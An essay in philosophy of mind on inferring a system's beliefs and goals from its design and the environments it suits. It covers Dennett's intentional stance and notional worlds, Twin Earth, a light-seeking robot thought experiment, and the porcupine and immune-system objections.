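# Inferring a system's goals from its capabilities and the environments it suits

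## What is it to treat a system as having beliefs and goals?

Goal ascription is explaining or predicting what something does by saying what it is trying to bring about. People do this to each other all the time, mostly without noticing, and also to dogs, companies and machines. It often gives the right prediction faster than any other method. It is much less clear what ascribing a goal commits the speaker to, or what evidence could show that a system has one goal rather than another.

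An observer might try to infer what a system wants from the surroundings that suit it. A woodpecker's beak and tongue serve it well in a wood full of grubs and badly almost anywhere else, and woodpeckers do go after grubs. The inference looks safe for the woodpecker, but less safe for a person with many skills or a machine that people can put to many uses. Judging the inference requires some account of what it means for a system to want something when the system may have no way of telling anyone. Much of the later discussion starts from the account of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

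### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do, and he called them stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance starts from what the system's parts are for and assumes that they work. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. ("Intentional" is a technical word here. It marks states that are about something, as a belief may be about the milk in the fridge.)

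Predicting a stone's fall requires only the physical stance. The height and the strength of gravity are enough to work out that a stone dropped from 1.5 metres lands after about 0.55 seconds. The design stance doesn't apply, because no part of the stone has a purpose. An observer could also predict the fall by saying that the stone wants to be as low as possible and believes that straight down is the way there, but the observer would need to know already that the stone would fall in order to pick that desire, and couldn't work out the landing time from it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the same point about the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern is rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it will stay put. This prediction is correct, but it adds nothing to what we already knew about the lectern.

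The design stance starts to be useful with a thermostat. A physicist could trace how a metal strip bends and closes a contact, but a tenant who knows what the device is for can just read the dial. Dennett's own example was an alarm clock. A glance at the outside is enough to predict when it will ring, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions assume that nothing has broken, so anyone predicting what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do has to go back to physics.

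John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that the intentional stance adds a little even for a thermostat. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) considers a thermostat that switches the heat off one degree above the set temperature, switches it on one degree below, and does nothing in between. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He granted that nobody needs these to understand thermostats, and that he ascribed them partly to provoke. But he argued that the same beliefs and goal apply to thermostats that measure and represent temperature by many different mechanisms.

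The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he called it his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. McCarthy, however, counted an ascription as legitimate only when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person. He also denied that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", which is the describer's phrase. His brief treatment does not really settle whether "too cold" could then carry the same information about a thermostat as about a person.

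The intentional stance is useful for predicting chess programs. Dennett observed in 1971 that the best programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent does better to ask what the most rational move would be, given the program's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information (the position on the board). This rarely identifies a single move, but Dennett later estimated that it usually eliminates about ninety percent of the legal ones. It fails when the program has a flaw or when the human is too weak a player to find the best move. The second limit now applies to everyone, since chess engines outplay all humans. Yet a person playing against an engine can still predict with great confidence that she will lose, so the intentional stance may be an excellent way to predict the outcome even when it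 is a poor way to predict the next step.

The intentional stance can make prediction much less work. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagined a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one fixed rule. Because that rule is the whole physics of the computer's world, we could predict its behaviour perfectly from the physical stance, but we would have to compute a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. From the intentional stance, we would only have to work out White's best move.

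### The steps of the intentional stance

In Dennett's procedure, the predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

"Ought" here means what a well-designed thing in that position would have, not what is morally required. For beliefs, Dennett's working rule is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie that the believer had good reason to trust. For desires, the observer starts with a basic list (survival, food, comfort, freedom from pain and so on) and adds whatever the system believes will help it get those things. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese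 at another, the observer credits it with true beliefs about both, a desire to eat and a desire to avoid danger, and predicts that it will go to the cheese.

When such a prediction fails, people usually keep the assumption of rationality at first and suppose that the agent missed some fact or weighted its goals differently than they had thought. This makes the method flexible, perhaps worryingly so. Dennett answers that such explanations eventually become ridiculous. If an interpreter has to claim that a woman mistook the bullets in a gun for chocolates wrapped in foil, the interpretation is wrong.

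### Goal, capability, function and fit

Everyday talk about what a thing is "meant to do" conflates several facts, any of which can be true without the others. A *capability* is something a system can bring about under given conditions, whether or not it is disposed to. For example, a locksmith can open your door but may not want to. A *goal* is an outcome that a system is disposed to bring about, adjusting what it does to circumstances. If the locksmith wanted to get in, she would try a second pick when the first one bent, and go round to a window when the lock held.

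The *function* of a part or trait is what it is for, given how someone designed it or how selection shaped it. The pick in the locksmith's bag is for moving the pins in a lock, and that remains its function when it sits in a drawer or a child stirs paint with it. *Environmental fit* is the match between a system's design and the surroundings in which that design serves it well. The locksmith's training and tools fit a town of ordinary keyed locks much better than a town of electronic keypads. Someone who knew all of this about her would still not know whether she lets locked-out tenants into their flats or robs them, because burglary and honest locksmithing require the same skills and do well in the same places.

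McCarthy saw the difference between having a goal and having a capability in his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered which thermostat had a false belief, but neither did. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck, so it had the goal without the capability. The family coped by shutting the whole system down until the house cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy noted that the system was physically capable of doing this itself but had neither the knowledge nor the will. He also thought people would one day have reason to say that a machine knows they want a reservation to Boston and can give it to them, but won't.

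### What an ascription claims

Suppose an observer says that the controller wanted the water off. Philosophers have interpreted such statements in at least three ways, and the interpretation determines what would count as getting the goal wrong.

On the most modest reading, saying that a system has beliefs and goals is only a useful way to describe it. Dennett came close to this view in 1971. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that such systems really have them, and he called the decision to ascribe them pragmatic. Robert Nozick raised a difficulty. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict human beings particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat, without ascribing beliefs to them. If belief is only a convenience for the predictor, then people would be believers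 for each other but not for the Martians, and it seems odd for a fact about people to depend on who is predicting them.

In his 1981 reply, Dennett moved to a stronger reading, on which ascribing beliefs and goals picks out a real pattern in behaviour. In his example, the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Anyone can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. Dennett had for a while called his view "instrumentalism", the usual name for the modest reading. Stich records in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard the label as a tactical error.

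Dennett made "real pattern" precise in 1991 by borrowing from information theory. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, in ten rows of ninety, takes 900 bits. If each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, with a few mistakes, a shorter message can state the rule and list the exceptions. A pattern is real, on this definition, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. With a quarter of the dots wrong at random, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions, plus a few for the rule, and the saving disappears only when half of the dots are wrong. An ascribed goal is a similar kind of rule. "She is trying to win" is short, covers many moves and allows for some blunders.

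Dennett accepted an awkward consequence of this reading. Two observers, Brown and Jones, may interpret the same woman differently, yet each may predict her well and dismiss their own failures as noise. If they disagree about what she will do on some important occasion, one of them may be right without there being any deeper fact about which of them identified her real desires. Dennett thought this possibility was practically negligible for human beings. McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking suggests why. The longer the coded text, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions both make sense of it. By the same reasoning, a simple device or a brief record of behaviour leaves much more room for rival goals. Millhouse (2021) has proposed a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system realises the pattern well, a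 short program should be able to compute the interpretation. Dennett's idea is still in use, and *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (Gładziejewski, 2025) takes it as a starting point.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents that help cause what people do, as Dennett (1988) summarises his view in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*. On this view, saying that someone wants coffee is a claim about her inner states, and it could be false even if it predicted everything she did. The best argument Dennett could find for the view was that a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of new situations, and the only known system of representation that could make this possible is something like a language. He thought this idea was worth pursuing but far from proved, since a regularity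 in behaviour need not have a matching internal regularity. Everyday talk about beliefs may not assume Fodor's view either. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) finds no sufficient reason to think that ordinary people are committed to beliefs as inner causes, and *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that belief-desire talk puts no substantive constraints on how the mind is built.

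Inferring goals from fit is easier to justify on the useful-description and real-pattern readings, because on those readings, most of what it takes for a system to have a goal is that attributing the goal keeps predicting its behaviour. On Fodor's reading, fit and behaviour are only evidence of a goal, which must be represented inside the system.

### Where fit enters

Someone taking the intentional stance can assign desires to a system before observing its behaviour, based partly on what the system needs. Dennett's clearest case from 1971 is a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and decay, but may otherwise be nothing like people. If they evolved by natural selection, an explorer can assume that they respond to common events in ways that usually help them survive and reproduce. She works out which things in their environment are dangerous or helpful to creatures with their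 constitution, then estimates which goals would serve them best and what information they could use. She ascribes beliefs and desires to match, which she may later revise.

She needs a starting point like this because behaviour alone doesn't determine what a system believes and wants. If a man standing under a tree wants to stay dry, his behaviour suggests that he believes it is raining, but if he wants to get wet, it suggests that he believes it is dry out in the open. Ascribing a belief therefore depends on ascribing a desire, and vice versa. Dennett named only three things that constrain both: the evident needs for survival, the regularities in behaviour, and the assumption of optimal design. Fit bears on the first and last of these, so the stance assumes a good deal of fit before any prediction comes true.

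But it justifies a step from needs to desires, which is narrower than a step from abilities to desires. Applied to the locksmith, it would credit her with wanting food, comfort and a living, and with wanting to open doors only so far as she believes that doing so will help her get them. An observer can learn from her skill which means are open to her. The two steps are easy to confuse in the case of a chess program, because its makers built its abilities around a single purpose, so anyone who sees what it is good at also sees what it is for.

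Fit also affects what a system's beliefs are about. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control unit, wired to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it concerns heat in particular. Suppose it is then given more ways of detecting cold, some geographical information, and the job of choosing and buying the fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which the same organisation would work, until it is hard to imagine any use for it except heating a room. At that point, he argued, it has beliefs about heat. The notional world, a description of how things are from the subject's own point of view, is a way of specifying beliefs that builds on this reasoning.

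## Can beliefs be read off the environment a system suits?

The inside of Dennett's thermostat doesn't determine what its states are about. A few years before he made that point, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had similarly argued that two people could be identical on the inside and still mean different things by the same word.

### What two identical people share

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is a different compound, which he called XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst. He set the story in 1750, about fifty years before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth may match in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his twin's refers to XYZ. If a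 traveller handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would mistakenly call it water.

The example is flawed because human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars can't be exact duplicates. Putnam gave other examples that avoid this problem. In one, he said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms. On a Twin Earth where people had swapped the two words, his duplicate would mean beech by "elm", though nothing in their heads would differ.

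Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to beliefs. On their view, Oscar believes that water is wet and his twin doesn't, because his twin has never encountered water. Tyler Burge added that a person's community matters as well as the local chemistry. He described a patient who thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, which is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. If everyone around the patient had used "arthritis" for rheumatic complaints in general, the same inner state would have been a different and quite possibly true belief.

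Yet the two Oscars both turn on the tap when they are thirsty, apparently for the same reason. Philosophers who think they share a reason look for it in *narrow content*, the part of a mental state's content that depends only on the subject's internal state. *Broad content* also depends on the subject's surroundings.

*Narrow Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes two arguments for narrow content that bear on prediction. The first is that causal powers should be compared in the same environment. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. By this test, Oscar and his twin have the same causal powers, so the content that explains their actions should be the same too. The second argument uses Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty, then moves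 to London, learns English there, and decides that London is not pretty. He never finds out that the two names refer to one city. The broad contents of his beliefs contradict each other, but his reasoning is faultless, and anyone who wants to predict where he will book a holiday needs to know how he thinks of each supposed city.

Some philosophers see no need for narrow content. Against the argument about causes, Burge replied that we often sort things by their normal surroundings. A heart and a similar organ for pumping waste would be different kinds of organ even if a surgeon could swap them. Putnam doubted that psychology could get far using only states that presuppose nothing outside the subject. He pointed out that such a psychology would have to redescribe even jealousy, since being jealous of someone ordinarily requires that person to exist.

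Those who do want narrow content have trouble saying what it is in a given case. They can't just say that both Oscars believe that the clear, odourless liquid in the lakes is wet, because a suitably altered Twin Earth would change what "liquid" and "lake" refer to, as it does with "water". Fodor suggested treating narrow content as a rule that takes each environment in which a person might have acquired a belief and returns the broad content that the belief would have there. For a belief about water, the rule returns a content about H2O for Earth and one about XYZ for Twin Earth. Fodor accepted that nobody could then state a narrow content in English, because the contents of English sentences are broad.

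### From habitat to notional world

In "Beyond Belief" (1982), Dennett proposed describing a world instead of translating a belief. This account relies on the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and, for the term "notional world" and the device of taking an organism out of its habitat, on unchecked memory of the essay. It doesn't draw directly on Dennett's text or those of the critics named below, so their wording and emphasis may differ.

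Suppose a zoologist receives a woodpecker and can't find out where it came from. She studies its structure (the chisel-like beak, the long tongue, the stiff tail feathers that brace it against something upright) and its dispositions, including what it does when it hears scratching under a surface. She then asks in which environments a creature with that structure and those dispositions would do well. There are many, including some with oaks, some with pines, and some with trees that have never grown on Earth. All of them have upright things with a surface that a beak can break and something edible inside. These common features make up the bird's *notional world*, and Dennett's idea was roughly that they capture how things are from the bird's point of view.

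For the two Oscars, the procedure gives the answer that Putnam's story seemed to rule out. Oscar's habits would serve him as well among lakes of XYZ as among lakes of H2O, so both kinds of world are on his list. His twin has the same habits and therefore the same list. In every world on it, a clear liquid that is safe to drink fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. The zoologist doesn't have to decide what either man's word "water" refers to, whereas someone using Fodor's rule has to know the broad content for each environment before the rule can return it. She also doesn't have to question anybody, so the method would work for a cat or a dog.

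However, the list can't consist of just whole worlds. Earth has both woods and deserts, so whether it suits the woodpecker depends on where the bird is. Philosophers handle this with *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and time. The list includes Earth centred on a woodpecker in a wood, but not Earth centred on the same bird in the Sahara.

A notional world may also differ from the real one, which is how the method allows for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a man in a dry valley reads a flood warning meant for another town, stacks sandbags against his door and carries his papers upstairs. His preparations suit worlds in which the river is about to rise, and the real world is not one of them. So the zoologist can't assume that a creature takes the world to be like the place where it lives. She has to work out from the creature which worlds would suit it, and only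 then compare them with its home.

The method describes a subject's outlook as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an objection, because it leaves no obvious way to divide the outlook into particular beliefs and say which brain state has which content. But this may be less of a drawback than it seems, because it may avoid a problem raised by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, who argue at length against narrow content. They imagined a man whose brain is perfectly symmetrical and who has two matching thoughts at once, one in each half. Both are "Kit is human", but one is about a person on his left and the other about a wax figure on his right. The thoughts are internally alike, so they must have the same narrow content, yet one is true and the other false. The case is awkward for anyone who assigns a narrow content to each thought. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne later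 conceded that assigning a single content to the whole man can avoid the problem in at least one way, though they expected other difficulties.

### Suited for what?

The zoologist's question about where the woodpecker would "do well" makes sense because we know roughly what doing well is for a bird. According to the encyclopedia, an environment suits a subject when the subject's attempts to satisfy its desires succeed there. We therefore have to specify the subject's desires before we can look for environments that suit it. For an animal, Dennett's basic list of survival, food and comfort will cover most of those desires.

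A hypothetical robot's only behaviour is to drive towards the brightest light it can detect. It is in a room with a single lamp, and under the lamp there may be a charger or a shredder that takes robots apart. Whether the room suits the robot depends on what is under the lamp and on what counts as success.

| | The lamp marks a charger | The lamp marks a shredder |
|---|---|---|
| Success is staying charged | Suits the robot | Does not suit it |
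| Success is its own destruction | Does not suit it | Suits the robot |

An observer who assumes that the robot succeeds by staying charged will find a charger under the lamp in every suitable room, and will conclude that the robot takes lamps to mark chargers. If the observer assumes instead that success is destruction, the suitable rooms will all contain shredders, and the observer will conclude that the robot takes lamps to mark shredders. The robot's wiring and behaviour are the same in both cases. Conversely, an observer who somehow knew that the robot took lamps to mark shredders could infer that it was seeking its own destruction. But nothing in the robot's design establishes what counts as success or what it takes lamps to mark, which was also the problem with the man under the tree.

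Watching the robot in its actual home doesn't settle what it wants or believes. If it drives into a shredder there, one observer can report that it wanted to destroy itself and succeeded, and another that it wanted to recharge but was misinformed. A recycling firm might well build machines that scrap themselves at the end of their working lives, so self-destruction is a possible goal, even if it may seem perverse. People find recharging a more natural goal because of what they know about who builds robots and why, which they couldn't learn from the list of suitable rooms.

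If beliefs come in degrees, even more combinations of beliefs and values fit the same behaviour. Suppose the robot values a charge at 1, a trip through the shredder at −9, and staying where it is at 0. If it gives the charger a probability of *p*, driving to the lamp is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9. If it values the shredder at −1 instead, any *p* above 0.5 is enough. Driving to the lamp in this room therefore doesn't show whether the robot is confident of reaching the charger and very averse to damage, or less confident and less averse.

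Success might also mean reaching the light. Every room with a lamp the robot can reach would then suit it, whether there is a charger, a shredder or nothing under the lamp. The robot's notional world would be just a place with a reachable lamp. This description is consistent with the robot's one habit and has the advantage of ascribing less to the robot. But it still needs an assumption about what counts as success, and that assumption again determines the belief.

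Economists face the same problem with people, and in favourable cases they can get around it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods for inferring beliefs and preferences from sequences of choices, and they conclude that behaviour alone doesn't determine both. One of their examples is a study of how professional tennis players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could recover those beliefs because they took the goal as known (a server scores 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and put plausible limits on the form the beliefs could take. That assumption about the goal is very reasonable for professionals. But if a player had taken a bribe to lose, researchers using the same method would place him in the top row of the robot's table instead of the bottom row, and would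 attribute to him some very odd beliefs about which serves win games.

Researchers can also do the reverse, assuming the beliefs and inferring the goal. Economists often assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations. If the robot is in a room with a charger under the lamp, this assumption implies that it knows the charger is there and must therefore want it. People often infer wants from surroundings in the same way in everyday life, as in the woodpecker example. But Rawat and Rust explain that even when researchers know the beliefs and the discount factor (how much the agent cares about later rewards), they need a further restriction on the rewards, such as already knowing what one option is worth in every situation. If that restriction is wrong, their model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will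 do when circumstances change.

Both directions also assume that the system chooses sensibly, which a robot with crossed wires might not do. It could want a charge, believe the lamp marks a shredder, and still drive to the lamp because it reliably picks the worse of its options. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) likewise argues that no one can infer what a person values from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans. Asking which worlds suit a creature makes a similar assumption, because it treats the creature's dispositions as a good way to get what it wants.

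### Faring best and being useful

Even with the goal settled, "suits" can mean at least two things. The obvious meaning is that a creature suits the environment in which it fares best. Taken literally, this makes the method fail, because every creature's notional world would be one that met its needs without effort. A woodpecker would fare best in a wood where grubs dropped into its open beak, and the robot in a room where its battery filled up wherever it stood. These worlds would differ because woodpeckers and robots need different things, but the differences would only repeat what we had already assumed about their desires.

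The ascription would also predict the wrong behaviour. A bird that wanted grubs and believed they were about to fall into its beak should sit still with its beak open, but the bird spends the day hammering at trees. This is a serious failure, because the point of ascribing beliefs from the intentional stance is to predict behaviour.

The faring-best reading can't account for beliefs about bad news. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that a homicidal maniac wants to kill him. He would fare much better in a world without the maniac, so the method selects that world and misses his belief that he is in danger. Robert Stalnaker, Stephen White and others raised related cases, and Stalnaker suggested that Dennett is better understood as meaning the worlds that a subject is best prepared to cope with.

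That suggests asking where a creature's features are *useful*, meaning where it does better with them than without them. Suppose a woodpecker in an ordinary wood finds forty grubs a day with its beak and would find two without it, while in paradise it gets a hundred either way. If suitability means faring best, paradise suits the woodpecker better. If it means usefulness, the ordinary wood does, because the beak adds thirty-eight grubs a day there and none in paradise. The man who fears the maniac may have fitted a second lock and begun sleeping at his sister's, precautions that are useful only in a world where somebody is after him. So if we define suitability as usefulness, we can again infer his belief that somebody is after him, which we couldn't do when we defined it as faring best.

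The comparison depends on what the creature would do without the feature, which isn't always obvious. A robot without its attraction to light might stand still, or it might wander about and find the charger by accident, in which case the attraction is less useful. The observer also can't simply assume that a creature believes it lives in the kind of world where a feature is most useful. A lock is most useful where burglars try the door every night, but few people who lock up at bedtime believe they live in such a place. They may think that a burglary is unlikely and that turning a key takes almost no effort. To work out how likely they think it is, the observer would have to know how much they mind being burgled, so estimating the strength of a belief again depends on knowing the strength of a desire.

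Usefulness also requires a standard of success, because a feature is useful only relative to a goal. The robot's attraction to light is useful in a room with a charger if it is trying to stay charged, and in a room with a shredder if it is trying to destroy itself. The usefulness reading does rule out paradise, since a world that gives a creature everything makes no use of its abilities. But on this reading, every useful feature counts as evidence of what the creature believes about the world, including a porcupine's quills, which would protect the animal even if it had no beliefs about predators.

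## What does the porcupine objection show?

The porcupine objection is that an animal's quills can't show that it believes predators exist, because it would have the same quills whatever it believed. The steps below are a reconstruction of the argument and don't draw on any philosopher's original text.

1. Quills make a porcupine better off only in worlds where other animals would attack it without them.
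2. A creature's notional world contains whatever makes its features useful.
3. So the porcupine's notional world contains animals that would attack it.
4. A creature's notional world is how it takes things to be.
5. So the porcupine believes that there are animals that would attack it.
6. But it would have the same quills if it took the world to be perfectly safe, or if it had no beliefs at all.

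Porcupines may well believe that some animals are dangerous, as the last step allows, but their quills are no evidence that they do. Suppose a keeper raises a porcupine by hand in an enclosure where nothing ever threatens it, and it walks up to every animal it meets. Its quills are useful where animals attack, but its habit of approaching them is useful where they are friendly. Applying the method would mean finding a world that suits both, perhaps one with many friendly animals and a few vicious ones, but nothing suggests that this porcupine believes it lives in such a world.

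The same reasoning gives odd results for people. Blood clotting is useful only where people get cut, and a newborn baby's blood clots, but few would conclude that the baby believes in sharp objects. The first step of the argument looks true and the fourth only says what a notional world is, so the natural step to revise is the second, which may have to count some features for less than others.

We can infer from a porcupine's quills that its ancestors faced predators. Dawkins (2017), in *The Genetic Book of the Dead*, compares an animal's adaptations to keys, from which a zoologist can reconstruct the locks they fitted. Webbed feet are evidence of water, and camouflage is evidence of the background against which an animal's ancestors hid. An animal can also carry evidence of very old environments. The ancestors of the Galápagos tortoise moved from water to land, back to water and on to land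 again, and Dawkins expects its genome to carry traces of every stage. Those traces would not show that a tortoise living on land believes it is at sea. In a later book, also called *The Genetic Book of the Dead* (Dawkins, 2024), he allows that an animal's design also reflects its present surroundings, so far as they resemble the earlier ones. If every predator on an island died out, the porcupines there would probably keep their quills for many generations, and the quills would then be evidence of predators that no living porcupine had met.

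### Three faulty steps

The objection also applies to goals. Quills are most useful to a porcupine that is attacked every day, but no one would say that porcupines want to be attacked. The quills don't establish that porcupines want to repel attackers either, though that sounds more plausible, because pursuing a goal involves adjusting to circumstances and fixed quills don't adjust. Three different mistakes can lead an observer to infer a belief or a goal from the quills.

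One mistake is to infer "this creature believes it is in environment E" from "this trait is useful in E". The baby's blood is a counterexample. If selection shaped the trait, its usefulness in E is evidence that the creature's ancestors lived somewhere like E, but the creature may now believe its surroundings are quite different.

Another mistake is to infer "it aims at X" from "it can do X". A porcupine's quills can injure the vet who is treating its foot, and a locksmith can open a stranger's door, but neither animal nor locksmith need have that aim. Even an outcome that a system regularly produces need not be its aim. Dennett once reported a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program represented that idea. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes one way this could happen. The program uses weak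 tactics to try to control the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. The queen comes out early in game after game because the opponents, not the program, have that goal.

A trait can have a function that the system with the trait doesn't aim at. The most tempting mistake is to infer "it aims at X" from "it has a trait for X", because saying what a trait is for already sounds like describing a purpose. The function of quills is to deter attackers, whatever the porcupine is trying to do. In people, functions and aims can even conflict. The function of clotting is to stop blood loss, but a blood donor is trying to give nearly half a litre. If her blood clots in the tube, the clotting performs its function but interferes with her aim. This leaves open whether a history of selection could give a system aims of its own, but such a history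 clearly doesn't make every function of a person's body one of her aims.

### Counting only what controls behaviour

A defender of the method could leave the quills out. Dennett wrote that an internal feature of a thing can be a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour. Quills don't regulate a porcupine's behaviour; they work by hurting a dog's nose. But porcupines raise their quills when something threatens them, and whatever controls the raising does regulate behaviour. The same distinction applies to the clam, Dennett's example of a very simple believer. He said that once a clam believes there is danger about, it keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed. The shell, which the clam has even when there is no danger, corresponds to the quills, and holding it closed corresponds to raising them.

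This reply removes the absurd belief, but also much of what made the method attractive. The zoologist with the unfamiliar woodpecker began from its beak, tongue and tail feathers, which don't control behaviour any more than quills do. She would have to rely on the bird's dispositions, such as hammering where it hears scratching, and could learn nothing about what woodpeckers believe from a stuffed specimen.

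The observer also can't ignore the body completely. Suppose a porcupine ambles away from a dog when a rabbit would run. Ambling makes sense for an unprotected animal only where nothing is hunting it, so an observer who left out the quills would conclude that the porcupine thinks it is safe from attack. She has to treat the quills as part of the circumstances in which ambling is useful, even though growing them isn't a sign of any belief.

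Controlling behaviour may also be too weak a test for belief. Cummins imagined a chess program with an instruction to bring the queen out if it is early in the game. The instruction makes the program play as if it believed that it should bring its queen out early, but in Cummins's view the program has no such belief. It executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The same program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores a description of the board that it can consult later. If Cummins is right, a reflex that raised the quills at any sudden noise could control a porcupine's behaviour without being a belief about predators.

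### Evidence and inference

Cummins suggested that the program can't use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or check it against evidence. It can reason from its description of the board, and can also check that description against evidence if it is able to learn. Under a stricter reply to the porcupine objection, therefore, only states that change with the evidence and combine with other states to produce new conclusions count, which excludes fixed quills because they do neither.

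Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, explained in more detail what it is for a state to combine with others. He used "subdoxastic" for states that help to cause our beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, viewers saw the patch float in front of the rest or sink behind it, and they couldn't say why. Something in the visual system must register the shift, but that state leads to little besides judgements about depth. A person who learned of the same shift from a measuring instrument could combine that information with almost anything else she believed. If she also believed that a shift meant her assistant had loaded the wrong slide, she would conclude that he had, whereas the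 state in her visual system wouldn't lead her to that conclusion.

Stich thought that people can also normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them. An observer can't use this test on a porcupine, but can at least look for signs that its states combine in inference. The two marks of belief may not always go together. A later essay with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers someone who consciously accepts a principle of grammar and believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

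Suppose two porcupines raise their quills at the smell of a dog. The smell has no other effect on the first. The second also stays up its tree, later takes a longer route to its food, and returns to the short route once it sees that the dog is chained. Whatever the smell produces in the second porcupine combines with what it has learned about routes, food and chains, so there is a fair case for saying that it believes a dangerous dog is nearby. The first may have only a reflex. So raising quills, though better evidence of belief than merely having them, isn't sufficient evidence.

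It is hard to say how much a state must combine with others to count as a belief. Gilbert Harman, whose view Stich discusses, held that we infer distances from retinal stimulation and that any premise in an inference is a belief. Retinal stimulations would then be beliefs. Stich accepted that we may make such inferences but denied that only beliefs can take part in them. He thought a belief must connect with a wide range of other states, but "wide" has no obvious threshold. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the states we express in words meet the tests of evidence and inference imperfectly. People do hold on to opinions after the evidence for them has collapsed, and fail to put together two things they know. The tests seem better suited to ranking states by how much they resemble beliefs than to separating beliefs from other states.

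### What an immune system expects

The immune system is a difficult case for this reply because it responds to evidence very well. Its white blood cells carry receptors that recognise particular pathogens, and after an infection some of the cells that recognised the pathogen remain as a memory of it. In *How a well-adapting immune system remembers*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2018) model this as learning. The system in their model has what they call beliefs, a probability distribution over how common each pathogen is. It updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each infection, and between infections it allows for pathogens coming and going.

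They show that a simple tally comes close to this ideal. The system keeps a count for each pathogen, adds one whenever it meets that pathogen, and lets the counts decay towards their starting values in between. It estimates a pathogen's share of future infections by dividing its count by the total:

expected share of pathogen *a* ≈ *n*ₐ / (sum of all the counts)

Suppose there are only two pathogens, A and B, and both counts start at 0.5, so each has an expected share of 50 percent. After one infection with A, the counts are 1.5 and 0.5, so A's expected share is 75 percent. If no more infections follow, the estimate drifts back towards 50 percent. The numbers of cells with each kind of receptor can store the counts, so the body needs no separate record of them.

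These states vary with evidence much as beliefs should, but they hardly combine with anything. A woman who had measles as a toddler, and has forgotten it, still carries the memory cells. She can't conclude from them that it is safe for her to nurse a child with measles, and would have to ask her mother or take a blood test. By Stich's standard, her immune memory is about as isolated as the states that register shifted dots. The immune system's estimates only change the numbers of various cells. That is a limited role for a belief, even if the immune system is treated as a believer in its own right, with beliefs only about pathogens. Mayer and colleagues themselves offer the model as a framework for interpreting immunity. *Immunology's theories of cognition* (2013) points out that words such as "recognition", "learning" and "memory" change their meaning with the immunological theory that uses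 them.

An earlier model shows how little fit would reveal even if we granted the immune system beliefs. In *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014) asked which mix of receptors would minimise the harm from a given set of pathogens. The answer depends only on the product of each pathogen's frequency and virulence. If pathogen A causes 4 percent of infections and does one unit of harm per infection, and B causes 1 percent and does four units, the best immune system protects equally against both. An observer who found this equal protection couldn't tell whether the system "expected" the two equally often or "minded" one of them more. The robot and the shredder raised the same problem in a simpler form.

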